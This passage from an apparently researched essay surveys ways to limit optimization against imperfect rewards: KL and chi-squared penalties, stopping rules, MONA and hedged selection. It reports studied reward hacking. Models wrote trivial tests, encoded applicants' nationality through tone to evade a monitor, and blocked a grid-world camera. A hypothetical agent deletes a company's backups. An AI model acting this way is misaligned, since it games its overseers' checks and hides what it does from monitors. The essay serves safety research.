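In every case the average score rises by at least 10 points. With normal scores, the smallest KL divergence that allows a 10-point gain is 50 nats, achieved by shifting the whole distribution upwards. Theorem 2 generalizes this to scores with a light tail. For these, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the average score, and the possible gain falls to zero as that limit approaches zero.

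In the last row, the power-law model behaves like the base model 99.9% of the time and produces an output with an extremely high score the other 0.1%. If true value has a light tail, the model's average true value is no higher than the base model's. Someone who inspected 100 of its outputs would have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing unusual.

Theorem 4 covers the favourable case, in which the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value. Since the score is value plus error, the factor exp(score/β) is the product of exp(value/β) and exp(error/β). Because the error is independent of the value, the second factor doesn't affect which values become more common, so training raises the true value as much as it would with a perfect score. If value has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as β approaches zero. Deleting the backups breaks the independence, because it raises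 the score and lowers the true value.

Theorems 1 and 3 prove that bad solutions exist, but not that training finds them. With a fixed β, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the score and the KL divergence will grow, which might also let true value rise. They worry more about a fixed cap on the KL divergence. In their toy model, an AI can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it hacks its reward and how extreme each hack is. Making the hacks more extreme uses up some of the permitted divergence, so the AI has to use less of it on answer quality or frequent hacking. Once scores are very high, it loses less by lowering answer quality than by hacking less often.

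Capping the reward removes the heavy tail but can introduce a new error. If a trading agent's reward stops changing beyond a gain or loss of $1 million, the agent has no reason to prefer losing $1 million to losing $100 million. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training current language models on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

### Penalizing unusual situations

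For an agent that takes many actions, the usual penalty compares each action with what the base model would have done, but small differences can add up. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give an example from a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where the true reward reflects the patient's health but the proxy prioritises the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time takes almost the same actions as the base policy, yet the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

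One proposal is to penalize changes in the *occupancy measure*, which records how often the agent reaches each situation and what it does there, using χ² divergence instead of KL divergence. The χ² divergence is the average of (new frequency / base frequency) − 1 over what the trained agent does. If training makes a one-in-a-million situation occur 1% of the time, this adds only about 0.09 to the KL divergence but about 100 to the χ² divergence. The χ² penalty closes the loophole in Theorem 1 for any score with a finite variance, because the average score can rise by at most √χ² standard deviations.

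Suppose that proxy and true reward have a correlation of r under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)),

with both gains in standard deviations. If r is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by 1, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.33 when χ² is 1.5. When χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

One of the tests used a traffic simulator with average speed as the proxy. Without a penalty, the automated cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway moving while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better).

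| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

For insulin, the new penalty came close to training on the true reward (−43.4), whereas the usual penalty didn't improve on the base policy. These figures are for the best of several penalty strengths, and identifying the best one requires the true reward. The theory suggests a strength based on r, but someone has to measure r too.

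This approach could protect the backups even if nobody had thought of them as important, because it is unusual for a company to have no backups. But the record of the situation would have to include storage. If it contained only the bill and the uptime, deleting the backups would look like an ordinary saving.

### When should training stop?

Overoptimization curves suggest stopping where the true reward peaks, but finding that peak requires measuring the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a stopping rule that requires only an upper limit on how wrong the proxy can be.

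A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a solid shape with flat faces, and every reward has a direction in which it rises fastest. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90° apart, moving in the proxy's direction raises both at first. When the path hits a face of the shape, it must turn and follow that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Further optimization leads to more turns, each with the same risk.

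Let θ be the largest possible angle between the proxy reward and the true reward. The rule is to stop as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its highest possible rate. By then the path has turned more than 90° − θ away from the proxy's direction. The true reward's direction may be another θ away, so continuing could lower the true reward.

On the recommender site from the resource argument, the proxy A + B and the true utility A + B + C + D are 45° apart, and sin 45° is about 0.71. The proxy rises at 0.99 times its highest rate at (1, 1, 7, 7), 0.71 times at (5, 5, 5, 5), and 0.53 times at (6, 6, 3.7, 3.7). The rule therefore stops the machine at (5, 5, 5, 5), which is the best feasible state. But it would stop there even if diversity and well-being were worthless, and the site would then have 29% less revenue and engagement than it could have had.

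Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems. Without it, the true reward fell after some point in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every one of these falls, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. The loss is this large because the rule stops when *any* reward within θ of the proxy might start to fall, although most would still be rising.

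One proposal is to estimate θ from expert judgements of the true reward, but the guarantee does not hold if the estimate is too low. This is a serious weakness when side effects are hidden, because experts who overlook the damage will overestimate the proxy's accuracy, so their estimate of θ will be too low. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and recommends either stopping early enough to leave a safety margin or restricting the model's capacity.

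Goldilocks' Law, a theorem by Marklund and colleagues, gives some theoretical support for moderate pressure. Their agent maximizes λ times the expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from the best policies a designer could choose with no information. The optimization pressure, λ, plays the role of 1/β. By Theorem 3, however few bits the designer conveys about their preferences, there is a proxy within that limit and a positive λ for which the agent does better than those uninformed policies. The theorem requires that some of those policies sometimes turn out better than others. Under the conditions of the paper's Theorem 1, full pressure on such a proxy would be catastrophic, so some intermediate pressure does better than either zero or full pressure.

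The server table has this pattern, with β = 3 better than either no training or β = 0.5. But Goldilocks' Law guarantees only that a suitable proxy and pressure exist. It gives no method for finding them, and the improvement could be tiny. Marklund and colleagues also point out that limiting an agent's capabilities limits its value, and they would like to see research on agents that keep learning what people want while carrying out tasks.

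### Limiting foresight

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) restricts only optimization across steps, and aims to prevent reward hacking in which an early step sets up a later one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a high reward at the end reinforces all the steps that led to it, including any that nobody understood. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each step only on its own immediate reward plus an overseer's rating of how useful the step will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer in advance.

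In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much they covered. The reward for the program depended on how many of those tests it passed. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, which its programs could easily pass. With MONA the measured reward was lower, but the programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

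The second experiment is closer to a hidden failure. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The applications were designed so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor but scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. It had learned to signal nationality through tone. When two applications differed only in whether the applicant was Welsh or English, it described the English applicant's finances more negatively. The model trained with MONA received the same rewards and penalties but did not learn this code.

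In the third experiment, an agent in a camera-monitored grid world had to push one block into a hole. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in a second block for another reward. With MONA, the agent pushed in one block as intended.

These benefits disappear if the approval depends on results. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's rating with the result of a loan decision made by a frozen copy of the model. The trained model then learned to signal nationality to the copy.

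MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as a program that lists the expected outputs. Whether it would protect the company's backups depends on what counts as a step. If each command is a step and the bill arrives at the end of the month, the saving can't reinforce the command that deleted the backups, and an administrator who rated that command in advance would probably reject it. If the developer treats the whole month's work as one step and rewards it according to the bill, the incentive to delete the backups is unchanged.

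### Is the cost acceptable?

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects satisficers and quantilizers to reduce performance significantly because they limit optimization across all of an agent's planning, and it does not expect the benefit to justify the loss. It rates short-sighted training with approval (MONA) as more promising, because people can often recognize a good step they would not have thought of themselves. It also notes that most methods for limiting optimization are untested on frontier systems, with MONA the notable exception.

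The objection that limits reduce performance is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how much is lost. Karwowski's losses of 10% to 44% support the objection, but in all of Laidlaw and colleagues' tests, penalized agents achieved far more true reward than unpenalized ones. The results differ largely because of the quality of the proxy. Limiting optimization causes no real loss when strong optimization was destroying value anyway, but when the check is reliable, as with computer-checked proofs, a limit only makes good solutions harder to find. This is an argument for setting the limit task by task.

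MONA can also keep a system from learning good strategies that an overseer wouldn't approve in advance. One example is a move the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, which top players at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They don't recommend it for current systems and advise better monitoring first.

### Hedged selection

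Developers can also adjust the strength of selection after training. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* calls this "hedging" and studies two alternatives to best-of-n:

- *Soft best-of-n* draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score), so a low λ makes the choice nearly random.
- *Best-of-Poisson* takes the best of a random number of answers. With evenly distributed scores, this comes within 0.007 nats of the ideal solution under a KL penalty, without any training.

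In one test, the grader scored 60,000 answers accurately except for the top 5%, where higher scores meant lower quality. With about 50 or more samples, well-tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. In tests with trained graders, tuning the strength of selection kept quality at its peak. When a grader was wrong throughout, it was best not to select at all.

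The tuning algorithm, HedgeTune, relies on a theorem that true quality has at most one peak or trough as selection gets stronger. The paper states this too generally, for any bounded measure of quality. For example, suppose answers are good if their scores fall between the 50th and 95th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and worthless otherwise. Best-of-n then selects a good answer 45% of the time at n = 1, 75% at n = 4, 2% at n = 100 and 63% at n = 10,000. The theorem holds if quality changes direction only once as the score rises, which may be common in practice.

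HedgeTune needs a sample of answers with true scores. Two methods from 2026 use warning signs in the answers or the scores instead. *From Curiosity to Caution* lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers. It worked best when this penalty had a weight of about 0.6 to 0.8 and the grader's score had the remaining weight. Gui and colleagues explain that Best-of-Tails, which Hsu, Lei and Chen proposed, estimates the shape of the scores' tail and uses it to set how cautiously it selects. Neither signal is specific to side effects. A side effect that often occurs in ordinary work would not look unfamiliar, and one that adds a modest amount to the score would hardly change the tail.

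### Many attempts

Even if a developer limits training, users can run the finished agent many times and keep the results that pass their own check. The table compares the untrained agent from the server example with the one trained at β = 3. Only plans that delete the backups can save more than $9,000, which gives the minimum figures in the last two rows.

| How the user chooses a plan | Untrained agent deletes the backups | Trained agent deletes the backups |
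|---|---|---|
| Takes the only attempt | 1% | 2.7% |
| Takes the first plan that saves $8,000 | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| Takes the biggest saving from 10 attempts | at least 3% | at least 16% |
| Takes the biggest saving from 100 attempts | at least 28% | at least 83% |

The benefit of limiting training mostly remains if the user accepts the first plan that passes a reasonable check, but it is lost if the user makes 100 attempts and picks the plan with the lowest bill.

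The effects of training and search multiply. If training makes no plan more than 10 times as likely as before, and a user then picks from 1,000 attempts, a plan can become up to 10,000 times as likely. A harmful plan that the base model produced once in a million attempts could then be the user's choice 1% of the time. Limits on training still help, because selection can only return plans that the model produces. If training makes a harmful plan ten times rarer, users need about ten times as many attempts to come across it.

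Users can also change the instructions they give a model and keep the wording that scores best. Wahi notes that limiting the length of these edits does not limit how much the model's behaviour changes, since one line can have a large effect.

Repeated attempts are a particular problem for MONA because a user who keeps the runs with the best final results is selecting whole sequences of steps, which MONA deliberately avoids during training. A model trained with MONA may seldom produce a harmful sequence, so the user might need many attempts before one appeared. But if the developer trains the next model on the runs users kept, that training will again reinforce every step that led to the final results.
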